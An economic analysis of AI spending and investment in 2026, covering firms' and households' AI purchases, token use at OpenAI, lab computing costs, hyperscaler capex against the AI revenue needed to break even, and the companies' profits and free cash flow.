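Ramp's records miss some AI use because employees use free tools or pay for accounts themselves. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, adds that the data leave out AI features built into other software. These gaps make Ramp's figures too low, and may explain why the share of firms that told the Atlanta Fed's economists they use AI (78%) is far higher than the share of Ramp's customers that pay for it.

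Ramp's customer base biases the estimate the other way, toward higher AI use. Ramp describes its customers as larger and faster-growing than most American firms, and quicker to take up new technology. Fewer than 10% are software startups, but a firm that moves its bills to a new online platform is probably also keener than average to try AI. Ramp (2025) called this "a fair criticism" when it launched the index. The FRED Blog post opens by claiming that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but this is true only of businesses on Ramp.

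Multiplying Ramp's figures by national employment, as Barrero and colleagues did with their own, would also be a mistake, because Ramp's medians give a startup with ten employees the same weight as a company with 10,000. Small companies can reach very high spending per employee more easily, so the top 1% of firms by that measure may employ much less than 1% of workers.

The records are better evidence of who spends the money. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of those businesses are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, while customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. If spending is this concentrated across the country, the Atlanta Fed's cap probably removes real purchases.

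AI made up 5.77% of Ramp customers' non-payroll spending in September, down from 5.96% in August. But spending is a poor guide to how much firms use AI, because prices are falling so fast. Among the customers whose token use Ramp tracks, token volume rose 37.1% between late September and late October, while their spending on tokens rose only 8.9%.

### Households

Household spending is harder to estimate, partly because sellers rarely separate personal subscriptions from business ones. Stanford HAI reports that 115 million American adults used generative AI in early 2026. If each had paid $20 a month, a common price for a chatbot subscription, households would have spent about $28 billion a year, or 0.085% of GDP. Some people pay for more expensive plans, but far more pay nothing, so the true figure is probably lower.

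A much larger number sometimes appears in discussions of consumers and AI. Stanford HAI cites an estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that generative AI gives Americans $172 billion of consumer surplus a year. They asked users how much money they would accept to give up all such tools for a month. The average was $125, and

$125 × 12 months × 115 million users ≈ $172 billion

This measures what the tools are worth to people, most of whom use free or very cheap versions. Adding it to firms' purchases would mix value with spending. The average is also far higher than the $11.40 the median user would accept.

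### $2,400 a day

Spending per person is highest inside the AI labs. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day in October. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

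The median quadrupled in about two months, which fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, comparable to a very good salary.

OpenAI doesn't pay that amount. It values the tokens at the list prices it charges customers, which include its profit margin. Anthropic's gross margin was about 40% in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, so running its models cost about 60 cents per dollar of sales. If OpenAI's costs were similar, $2,400 of tokens would cost it $1,440, and the yearly figure would be $360,000. Large customers often get discounts, so they may also pay less than the list price.

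List prices may also overstate what the tokens are worth to OpenAI, because a researcher with free access will run an agent on an idea that is unlikely to work and that nobody would pay $500 to try.

However, when chips are scarce, the real cost of using them is the value of what else they could have done. If OpenAI could have sold the same capacity to customers, it gave up revenue close to the discounted price. Its chips have other uses. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing that researchers used for those models fell by 59% in a week, but greater use of other models made up about 85% of the drop. The cost to OpenAI is therefore probably well below $2,400 a day, though higher than the electricity bill.

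In this median, "researcher" means anyone in OpenAI's research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The figure covers only their use of AI agents. The chips that train new models are a separate and much larger expense.

No ordinary company spends at this level, though a few are getting closer. Ramp wrote in June that even its top 1% of firms spent less than half a typical engineer's salary on AI per employee. In October the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee a month, which is less than half an engineer's salary only if the engineer earns more than about $245,000 a year.

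The average per employee also understates spending on engineers. If engineers make up a third of a firm's staff and account for 72% of its AI spending, as they do across Ramp's data, a firm that spends $10,200 a month per employee would spend about $22,000 a month per engineer, or $264,000 a year. Some firms in the top 1% may therefore already spend more on AI for each engineer than on that engineer's pay.

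### Computing and staff costs at AI labs

The labs' total computing bills are larger than their payrolls. Epoch AI compares the two for Anthropic and two Chinese labs, Minimax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
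| Computing to run models for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Computing ÷ staff | at least 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

The ratio for Anthropic is a minimum because Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from rent, marketing and other expenses. It is also the least certain of the three ratios. Epoch AI calculated it from press reports of the company's projections in December 2025, and calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative."

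None of these ratios measures how much work AI has taken over from staff. Computing is a lab's main input, so a lab can spend more on it than on staff without having replaced anyone, just as an airline can spend more on fuel than on pilots. The $2.7 billion that Anthropic spent on running models for customers depended on how much those customers bought, and most of the research computing presumably went to training runs and experiments that people could never have done by hand.

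OpenAI's $2,400 is closer to the relevant figure because it counts AI that researchers use in their own jobs. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the capital share of spending on AI research, which is roughly the part that goes to machines instead of people. They recommend also looking at other measures, such as the number of researchers and how they spend their time, because no single measure tracks automation perfectly.

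### Why the ratio doesn't measure lost jobs

Suppose a firm pays $10 million in wages and $500,000 for AI, so its AI spending is 5% of its wages. If it doubles its AI budget and keeps all its workers, the ratio rises to 10%. If the price of tokens then halves and the firm uses twice as many, AI does twice as much work but the ratio stays at 10%. The ratio would also rise if the firm dismissed workers, so telling these cases apart requires other evidence.

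*Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) describes a study that linked Ramp's payment records to Revelio Labs' workforce data for more than 21,000 American firms. Two years after adopting AI, firms that spent heavily on it had about 10% more employees and 12% more entry-level employees. Firms that spent little had no statistically significant change.

"Heavily" here means being in the top third of adopters by spending per employee, and about $30 per employee a month in the first three months was enough to qualify. The study therefore covers few companies that spend like today's top 1%.

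It also can't establish that AI caused the hiring. Adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms, and more of them had venture capital. A startup that has just raised $50 million will probably hire engineers and buy them coding tools in the same month. The result does show that high AI spending and a growing workforce often go together, so the spending can't be read as a count of replaced workers.

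In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) concludes from the timing of AI use that employees still start and supervise most of it. If agents did most of their work without people, firms would use nearly as much AI on Sundays as on any other day, and Sunday's share of weekly use would be close to one-seventh, or 14.3%. It was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6.5% for ordinary card payments.

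That seems right about who starts the work, but it doesn't show how much of the work AI does. An employee could give an agent a task on Tuesday morning that would once have taken a colleague until Thursday, and the agent would still use the tokens on a weekday.

According to OpenAI's records, by August its research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labor. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An hour of agent time may also achieve much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's time, so 3.1 agent workdays can't be counted as the output of three additional researchers.

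### Hyperscaler capex and the national wage bill

In *Compute-to-Labor Ratio*, Poleg divides the capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle over the past four quarters by total US compensation of employees over the same period. Until November 2026, he instead multiplied the latest quarter by four, which made the ratio too high relative to actual spending.

Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of $800 billion for the five companies in 2026 puts the ratio at about 4.9%, up from roughly 2.6% in 2025. Poleg uses the ratio to compare scale and doesn't claim that the machines replace the workers whose pay is in the denominator.

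Even as a comparison of scale, the ratio of capex to compensation is too high, because the capex isn't all American or all for AI. Goldman Sachs's figure of $581 billion for AI investment in the United States is a better match, and equals 3.6% of compensation. Some of the capex also pays American workers, such as those who pour the concrete and install the wiring, so that money is counted in both capex and compensation.

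The equipment also lasts several years, while a year's pay covers only one year of work. Spread over five years, the $800 billion would come to $160 billion a year, or about 1% of compensation, not counting equipment the companies bought in earlier years.

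## Whether AI revenue can pay for the investment

AI revenue does not yet cover the cost of the data centers companies are building. The largest American builders take in roughly $180 billion a year from AI, and a Goldman Sachs analyst estimates they need about $300 billion to break even. By 2030 they may need trillions, because they plan to spend more every year. Whether they earn that much depends mainly on how long AI chips keep making money and how far the price of computing falls as new data centers open.

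### Spreading the cost over several years

The five biggest hyperscalers' capex of about $800 billion in 2026 is roughly four times what customers worldwide pay AI labs and application companies in a year. But the equipment earns money for several years, so revenue in any one year only has to cover that year's share of the cost. A data center owner needs

required revenue = depreciation + running costs + return on capital

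Running costs are mainly electricity, maintenance and staff. The return on capital is what investors could have earned on an equally risky investment. If the return is zero, the owner only gets its money back.

Goldman Sachs used a version of this formula in September 2026, and 张, in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, reports its assumptions. Applied to $800 billion of capex, they give the following:

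- Chips, servers and networking make up 70% of the cost, or $560 billion. Over five years, that is $112 billion a year.
- Land and buildings cost $240 billion and last 15 years, which adds $16 billion a year.
- A gigawatt of capacity costs $42 billion to build and $0.84 billion a year to run. The $800 billion buys 19 GW, with running costs of $16 billion a year.
- The assets' value falls from $800 billion to zero, so the owner has about $400 billion tied up on average. A 15% return on that is $60 billion after tax, or about $76 billion before tax.

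| Chip life | Chip depreciation | Buildings and running costs | Return before tax | Required revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $187 billion | $32 billion | $76 billion | $295 billion |
| 5 years | $112 billion | $32 billion | $76 billion | $220 billion |
| 6 years | $93 billion | $32 billion | $76 billion | $201 billion |

The return is slightly too low because buildings lose value more slowly than chips. The 70% share for equipment seems reasonable. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions*, an earlier study, gives about 65% for 2026.

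These amounts cover only one year's capex. If the companies spent $800 billion every year, after five years they would own five years' worth of equipment and need $1.1 trillion of revenue a year. Comparing one year's capex with one year's revenue is therefore most misleading early in a boom, when most of the equipment is new.

The formula also gives the amount data center owners must receive, which is less than customers must pay AI labs. If labs spend about 60% of their revenue on computing, as Anthropic does, they need sales of about $370 billion to pay data center owners $220 billion.

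### How long chips earn money

Shortening the chips' life from five years to three raises the required revenue by a third. Raising the required return from 15% to 17% adds only about $10 billion, or 5%. Goldman Sachs lists chip life first among the assumptions that determine how much capital the AI buildout needs.

Technology companies generally expect AI chips to last five to six years. According to 赵 in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, skeptics think three years is more realistic, partly because Nvidia releases better chips every year. Heat may also wear the chips out early, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, although owners can move older chips to less demanding work.

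An old chip still works after a better one comes out. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $3 million to buy and about $190,000 a year to run. Once the owner has paid for the rack, running it makes sense as long as it brings in more than $190,000 a year. This gives owners a reason to keep old racks for longer, but only while the data center has electricity to spare. If the site is already using all the power it can get, a newer rack could do far more work with the same power, and the owner may replace the old one while it is still profitable.

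Chips also rent for less as they age. If the rent falls by 30% a year, the first year brings in 36% of the chip's five-year income. An owner who waits two years for customers therefore loses more than half of what the chip could have earned, even if it works for ten years.

### The $600 billion question

In 2024, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia estimated that AI would have to bring in $600 billion a year to justify the chips that companies were buying. That was about six times a generous estimate of actual AI revenue. According to Longterm Wiki, he doubled Nvidia's revenue to account for the rest of the data center, then doubled it again to leave a margin for the companies selling AI to end users. J.P. Morgan later estimated that the industry would need about $650 billion a year in revenue to earn a 10% return.

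Customers now pay about a third of Cahn's $600 billion, up from at most a sixth in 2024. But investment has also grown, and doubling the hyperscalers' 2026 capex, as in Cahn's second step, raises the required revenue to $1.6 trillion.

Cahn's method counts the whole cost of a data center in a single year, so it overstates the revenue the industry needs early in a boom. If chips last five years, the formula above gives $370 billion of customer spending for the same capex, less than a quarter of Cahn's figure.

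### The gap since 2024

In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, the Stanford economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) estimate that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it, a gap of nearly $1 trillion. To account for assets that last several years, they use a discounted cash flow model, in which money counts for less the later it arrives, to calculate how much revenue would make the spending worthwhile.

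The six companies need $2.4 trillion in AI revenue over the next six years to break even, or $3.8 trillion to match the return on their existing businesses. In the next year alone they need $520–850 billion, roughly three to four and a half times this year's figure, which implies that their AI revenue is now about $180 billion a year.

The $1 trillion gap is weaker evidence than these requirements, because any fast-growing investment produces a gap at first. Suppose a company spends $100 billion at the end of 2025 and $200 billion at the end of 2026, and each dollar earns 40 cents a year for five years. At the end of 2026 the company has spent $300 billion and taken in $40 billion, even though each dollar spent will eventually bring in $2.

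Some growth rates attached to this analysis are also misleading. Peck writes that the companies must triple or quadruple their AI revenue every year for a decade. Tripling it ten times would multiply it by 59,000, so the economists cannot have meant that. They say revenue must grow 13 to 45 times in six years. The lower figure seems to come from dividing six years of required revenue ($2.4 trillion) by one year of current revenue ($180 billion). The required revenue averages $400 billion a year, a little over twice what the companies earn now.

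The argument about timing is stronger. Only 5% of American mechanical power was electric in 1900, and it took another 30 years to reach 80%. Factories had to rearrange their floors before electricity made them much more productive. If firms need even ten years to reorganize around AI, the chips bought in 2026 will be obsolete before most of the benefit arrives.

### Goldman Sachs's lower hurdle

Goldman's September report covers the same six companies but only their 2026–27 capex, which it puts at $1.73 trillion. To earn a 15% return, they need about $1.42 trillion of revenue from 2028 through 2030, or roughly $474 billion a year. For a return of zero, they need about $920 billion over those three years.

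That is $307 billion a year. Another Goldman analyst, Ryan Hammond, puts the break-even point at a similar $300 billion in 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026). Current AI revenue is about $180 billion, well below break-even, though much of the equipment is not yet running.

The $1.42 trillion is less than the companies will spend, because it counts only three years of revenue from assets that last five to fifteen years. Goldman also calculates its 15% return on $863 billion, an average year's capex, instead of the full $1.73 trillion. This is defensible because the assets lose value over time, but an investor who wanted 15% on the original cost would need about $640 billion of revenue a year.

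Goldman's main evidence that the companies can reach its target is their backlog, the value of contracts that customers have signed but not yet used. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a combined cloud backlog of $1.69 trillion in mid-2026, up 152% in a year. To reach the target, they need about $1 trillion from 2028 through 2030, equal to 59% of that backlog.

That percentage makes the backlog look more reassuring than it is. 赵 notes that the backlog includes commitments unrelated to cloud computing and that much of it comes from a few AI labs, which need continued funding to pay. Some contracts, such as Anthropic's with Amazon, run well past 2030. Part of the revenue also has to pay for equipment the companies bought before 2026.

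The cost assumptions may also be too low. Nvidia expects to earn about $40 billion per gigawatt from its next generation of chips, up from $25 billion for the current one. That would leave almost none of Goldman's $42 billion per gigawatt for buildings. The more expensive chips also do more computing per gigawatt, so the cost of each calculation could still fall. But if chips last three years instead of five, the six companies need about $635 billion a year, and chips bought in 2026 will stop generating revenue before 2030.

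### Trillions by 2030

Goldman leaves out the $4.14 trillion it expects the companies to spend from 2028 through 2030. Estimates that include later spending are much larger. Bernstein and Cummings, using $5.7 trillion of capex from 2026 through 2030, calculate that the investment requires $13.1–18.7 trillion in revenue over the next ten years. The low end roughly equals the six companies' total revenue over the past ten years.

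Several other analysts have reached similar results. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) reports estimates clustered between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030. It describes this as five or six times current revenue, which implies about $500 billion today. That must be a much broader measure than the $180 billion for the six companies. The analysts probably also rely on similar capex forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different data.

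According to Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*, the consulting firm Bain puts the revenue needed to break even lower, at $2 trillion, but still expects a shortfall, with AI revenue of at most $1.2 trillion.

The largest published estimate of the shortfall in AI revenue is Gartner's, described in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). Gartner expects data center owners worldwide to invest $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030. They need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover that investment and their financing costs and earn a 12% return. Gartner expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion, because no more than 30% of what customers spend on AI software, services and consumer products will reach them.

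Requiring this by 2030 appears to repeat the problem of charging the whole cost of a data center to a single year. Capex approaches $2 trillion in 2030, and equipment installed that December will have had no time to earn anything. If capex follows a path consistent with Gartner's totals and assets last as long as Goldman assumes, only about $2.8 trillion of the $7.5 trillion will have depreciated by then. Adding running costs and a 12% return brings the required revenue to a little over $5 trillion. The shortfall is then about $1.6 trillion instead of $4.9 trillion, which is still large. Revenue of $3.6 trillion would cover depreciation and running costs but leave very little return.

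Gartner (2026) warns that owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030. It does not expect a 12% return before the end of 2032. Small cloud companies that specialize in AI are the most exposed, because they have no search or retail business to support them while they wait.

| Estimate | Investment | Revenue needed | Revenue period |
|---|---|---|---|
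| Bernstein and Cummings | $1.2 trillion since 2024 | $2.4–3.8 trillion | Next six years |
| Goldman Sachs | $1.73 trillion in 2026–27 | $1.42 trillion | 2028–2030 |
| Gartner | $7.5 trillion in 2025–2030 | $8.5 trillion | Through 2030 |
| Bernstein and Cummings | $5.7 trillion in 2026–2030 | $13.1–18.7 trillion | Next ten years |

Bernstein and Cummings estimate that each dollar invested in AI must bring in at least $2 of revenue to break even. Goldman's assumptions imply a lower figure over the life of the chips, probably because they include so few other costs. Running costs are only about 7% of Goldman's required revenue, which leaves little to pay a cloud business's engineers and salespeople.

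### A server rack that pays for itself in a year

Carpinelli and colleagues present the best evidence that data centers can pay for themselves quickly. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips costs $3 million, and land, buildings, electrical systems and cooling bring the total to about $4.5 million. In October 2025, CoreWeave and Amazon listed such a rack at about $760 an hour, or $6.6–6.7 million a year. Oracle charged $1,152 an hour, or $10.1 million a year.

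At CoreWeave's price, the owner would recover its investment in

$4.5 million ÷ ($6.6 million − $0.2 million) = 0.7 years

At Oracle's price, it would take less than six months. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate about a year, to allow for costs and discounts they could not measure. If that is right, a chip can be a very good investment even if it is obsolete after three years.

The builders also have reasons to expect demand to last. More than a billion people were using AI services three years after ChatGPT's launch, a level the internet took about 15 years to reach. Data centers were running close to capacity, and most firms still had far to go in adopting AI. A company that builds too little may have to limit customers' use or send their questions to weaker models, and could lose them to a competitor. Because building too little is a risk as well as building too much, spending heavily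 before the revenue arrives can be reasonable.

But most large customers sign multi-year contracts at a discount to the list price. Some racks also stand idle, and some chips fail. The owner has to pay for the software and staff needed to rent out the rack, though it may earn extra from storage and networking. If the owner collects half of CoreWeave's list price and rents the rack 60% of the time, it takes in about $2 million a year and needs two and a half years to recover the cost. Amazon told investors in 2026 that its servers and networking equipment break even after about three years, Zhang reports.

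Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply about 5,850 racks per gigawatt, so the rack can be compared with estimates for whole data centers. Morgan Stanley's estimate below comes from 赵.

| | Revenue per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Rack rented all year at October 2025 list prices | $39–59 billion |
| Morgan Stanley's assumption for chip rental | $22.9 billion |
| Goldman's requirement for a 15% return | $11.6 billion |
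| Goldman's requirement for no return | about $7.5 billion |

Owners could collect only 30% of the lowest list price and still meet Goldman's 15% target. The prices they received in 2026 were also well above Goldman's long-run assumption, according to 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026).

Companies report much less revenue than list prices would imply. At CoreWeave's list price, a rack earns almost $1.50 a year for each dollar invested. At that rate, the $633 billion that hyperscalers spent on AI capacity from 2023 through 2025, by Goldman's count, would now earn more than $900 billion a year. Bernstein and Cummings's estimate implies about $180 billion, or 28 cents per dollar invested. Including half of 2026's capex, since some of that equipment is already running, lowers the return to about 17 cents per dollar.

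Goldman's 15% return requires 27 cents per dollar, and breaking even requires 18. By this rough measure, the companies are between barely breaking even and earning a decent return. Goldman's analysts, however, think returns on existing capex are almost certainly above 15%. Part of the difference may come from equipment that companies use themselves, which earns no rent.

Scarcity also keeps prices high, but it may not last. Goldman expects the world to add about 20 GW of AI data centers in 2026, 35 GW in 2027 and 57 GW in 2028. Unless demand grows as fast, owners will have to cut prices to fill them. An owner with idle chips will accept any rent above running costs. Those are about 3% of CoreWeave's list price, so prices could fall very far in a glut.

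If a lab rents a data center with investors' money, the data center can earn back its cost while the AI industry as a whole loses money. Anthropic now earns more from customers than it spends on computing, but a lab that does so may still lose money after paying its researchers.

### What the builders must be expecting

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask what companies must believe for the investment to make sense, rather than how much revenue it needs. They use the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022. They assume that equipment lasts four years and that the 2022 spending just replaced what wore out, which implies that the companies started with $155 billion × 4 = $620 billion of equipment.

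From 2024 through 2027, the five companies will invest $2,452 billion, including a projected $1,090 billion in 2027. In the model, a company's ideal stock of equipment rises in proportion to its productivity, so if productivity doubles, the company wants twice as much equipment. If the stock has to grow by a factor of *m*, then

$2,452 billion = $620 billion × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m*]

The 0.25 is the replacement of equipment that wears out in the first year, *m* − 1 is the expansion, and 0.75*m* is the replacement of a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. This gives *m* ≈ 2.7, which means the companies are investing as if AI had made their sector 2.7 times as productive. If the true gain is smaller, they have overinvested.

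In the model, the AI sector's output rises from $870 billion a year to about $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027. This productivity gain alone adds 5 percentage points to US GDP growth by 2030. The economists see a 25% chance of two more gains of the same size, which would raise that to 58 points. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7% over ten years.

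If companies want the same return before and after the boom, the required return cancels out and does not affect the result. The $155 billion starting point includes Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI, and removing that spending would make the implied productivity gain larger.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong, as telecom companies were in the 1990s. Competition could also lead to overbuilding. If five companies each build enough to win the whole market, their combined investment is a poor guide to the size of that market. The economists therefore repeat the calculation for each company, assuming it will be the only survivor. The implied gain is still 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. This addresses part of the objection about competition, but all five could still be too optimistic. Investment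 could also understate managers' expectations if they are cautious or limit capacity to keep prices high.

### Returns that never appear as AI revenue

Meta accounts for $309 billion of the capex in Goldman's calculation, or 18% of the total, but it mostly uses its data centers for its own products. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says that Meta's AI work has apparently paid off through better ad targeting. If a shoe company pays Meta more because its ads reach people who are more likely to buy, Meta records the money as advertising revenue. An analyst who compares the capex only with sales of AI would therefore include the cost of Meta's chips but miss the revenue they helped produce.

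Meta needs about $85 billion a year from its 2026–27 capex to earn the 27 cents per dollar that Goldman's target requires. Better ads could provide some of that, but it is hard to tell how much, because advertising revenue also grows when Meta gains users or the economy does well.

AI can also protect revenue that a company already has. Suppose Google would lose $20 billion a year of search advertising to chatbots if it did not add AI to its search engine. Spending $10 billion a year to prevent that would be a good investment, even though Google's revenue would not rise. But this kind of return adds nothing for the industry as a whole, because Google keeps money that its competitors would otherwise get. The return from ad targeting is also partly a transfer between companies, as when an advertiser moves its budget from a newspaper or television station to Meta.

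## Profits and cash flow of the companies that build and sell AI

So far, most of the profit from AI has gone to the companies that sell chips and computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion, and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google made a combined $29 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic lost more than $11 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were profitable, but they spent more cash than their businesses generated.

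### Profits from the chip designer to the labs

Operating income, or operating profit, is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including depreciation. It leaves out taxes, interest and gains on investments. The table uses results published by Nvidia, Amazon (2026) and Meta (2026), Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Anthropic's figures come from its filing, and OpenAI's from The Next Web's November report *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

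| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Revenue | Operating income | Operating income a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (quarter to October 25) | 115.8 | 77.5 | 36.0 |
| Amazon's cloud business (AWS) | 46.0 | 17.8 | 11.4 |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft, whole company | 92.3 | 45.9 | about 38 |
| Meta, whole company | 64.6 | 13.0 | 20.5 |
| Anthropic | 17.0 | −0.6 | |
| OpenAI | about 10 | −10.9 (adjusted) | |

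Nvidia kept 67 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit, compared with 39 cents at AWS and 36 cents at Google Cloud. Much of Nvidia's profit comes directly from hyperscalers' capital spending. Hyperscale customers provided $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Not all of the cloud profits come from AI, because AWS and Google Cloud also host ordinary websites and databases. The growth in those profits is a better guide to AI's contribution. Operating income rose 56% in a year at AWS and more than tripled at Google Cloud. However, Google Cloud's profit probably excludes much of the cost of developing Gemini. Alphabet's two main segments, Google Cloud and Google Services, together made about $50.3 billion, but about $9.7 billion of costs and losses outside them, probably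 including that Gemini spending, reduced the company's total to $40.6 billion.

Microsoft reported the quarterly revenue of its cloud platform, Azure, in dollars for the first time. Revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Microsoft did not publish Azure's profit.

Meta is the only profitable company in the table whose operating income fell. Its revenue grew 26%, but its costs grew 68%. AI spending and billions of dollars in legal settlements both contributed to the rise in costs, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

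OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Its full operating loss was probably larger than the adjusted figure of $10.9 billion, because adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as shares given to employees. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter. If that is right, Microsoft alone received as much as OpenAI's entire revenue, and investors had to cover almost all of OpenAI's other costs.

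Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It lost $567 million in the quarter, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue, after buying around $5 billion of short-term computing. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $2.16 for every dollar it took in during 2025.

### How Alphabet made a profit and ran short of cash

Capex uses up cash at once but reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it pays for new long-lived assets. Subtracting capex gives free cash flow:

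free cash flow = operating cash flow − capex

*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) includes enough of Alphabet's accounts to trace how the company could report a profit and still have negative free cash flow.

| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Net income | 26.5 |
| Add back depreciation | +8.4 |
| Add back pay in the form of shares | +8.6 |
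| Add back losses on securities | +9.0 |
| Cash tied up in inventory, unpaid bills and similar items | −17.4 |
| Everything else | +7.2 |
| Operating cash flow | 42.3 |
| Capex | −51.4 |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 |

Depreciation, share-based pay and losses on securities reduced net income without using cash, so the cash flow calculation adds them back. Alphabet paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment but deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from its profit. If it had deducted the full $51.4 billion at once instead of depreciation, its operating income of $40.6 billion would have been a loss of about $2.4 billion.

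Alphabet's free cash flow was about $34 billion lower than a year earlier. Higher capex accounted for about $27 billion of the drop and lower operating cash flow for about $6 billion. Inventory has grown from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion since the end of 2025, possibly because Google now sells its own AI chips as complete systems. Without the $17.4 billion that went into inventory, unpaid bills and similar items, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. Those items can reverse from one quarter to the next, so a single negative quarter is weak evidence of a lasting deficit.

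Alphabet's depreciation will almost certainly keep rising. It grew 49% over the year, while capex grew 114%. Goldman Sachs assumes that 70% of the industry's capex goes to equipment that lasts five years and the rest to buildings that last 15. If Alphabet follows that pattern and keeps spending $51.4 billion a quarter, its depreciation would reach about $41 billion a quarter after five years, as much as its operating income now. Alphabet would then need far more revenue to keep its profit at the current level.

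This may happen sooner at Microsoft. The Chinese news service Cailianshe (2026) reports that about 75% of the company's capex now goes to short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier.

### When capex overtook cash flow

Epoch AI compared the capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, using the companies' quarterly and annual filings. It fitted an exponential trend to each total from the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. At those rates, the ratio of capex to cash flow rises by 38% a year:

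1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38

Epoch AI found that the two trends would meet around the third quarter of 2026. Depending on where the cash flow trend starts, the date ranges from the second to the fourth quarter. Adjusting for seasonal patterns, such as Amazon collecting a lot of its cash at the end of the year, delays it by about a quarter.

The third-quarter results fit the forecast for the group, though two companies ran short of cash earlier than expected.

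| Company | Epoch AI's forecast | Free cash flow in the filings |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | −$42.4 billion over the 12 months to September |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Negative in the second and third quarters of 2026 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Still positive |

Meta's figure comes from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Alphabet's free cash flow over the past 12 months is still positive, at $19.7 billion, but has fallen 73% in a year. According to Epoch AI, Oracle's capex exceeded its cash flow even before the forecast began.

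A rough sum suggests that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft is now well below zero. Amazon's capex was $75.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), and its operating cash flow averages about $42 billion a quarter, which leaves a deficit of about $34 billion. Adding Alphabet and Meta brings the deficit to $45 billion. Microsoft would have needed $45 billion of free cash flow to offset this, but its net income for the quarter was $36.6 billion.

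Faster growth in capex explains much of the early shortfall. Over the 12 months to September, Amazon's capex grew 82% and its operating cash flow grew 29%, also above Epoch AI's trend. Amazon still plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, though this includes robots and satellites as well as data centers (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable. It can reasonably borrow to build something that will earn money for years, and Amazon could stop the outflow by building less. But while the outflow continues, the pace of construction depends partly on lenders and shareholders.

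### Borrowing and selling shares
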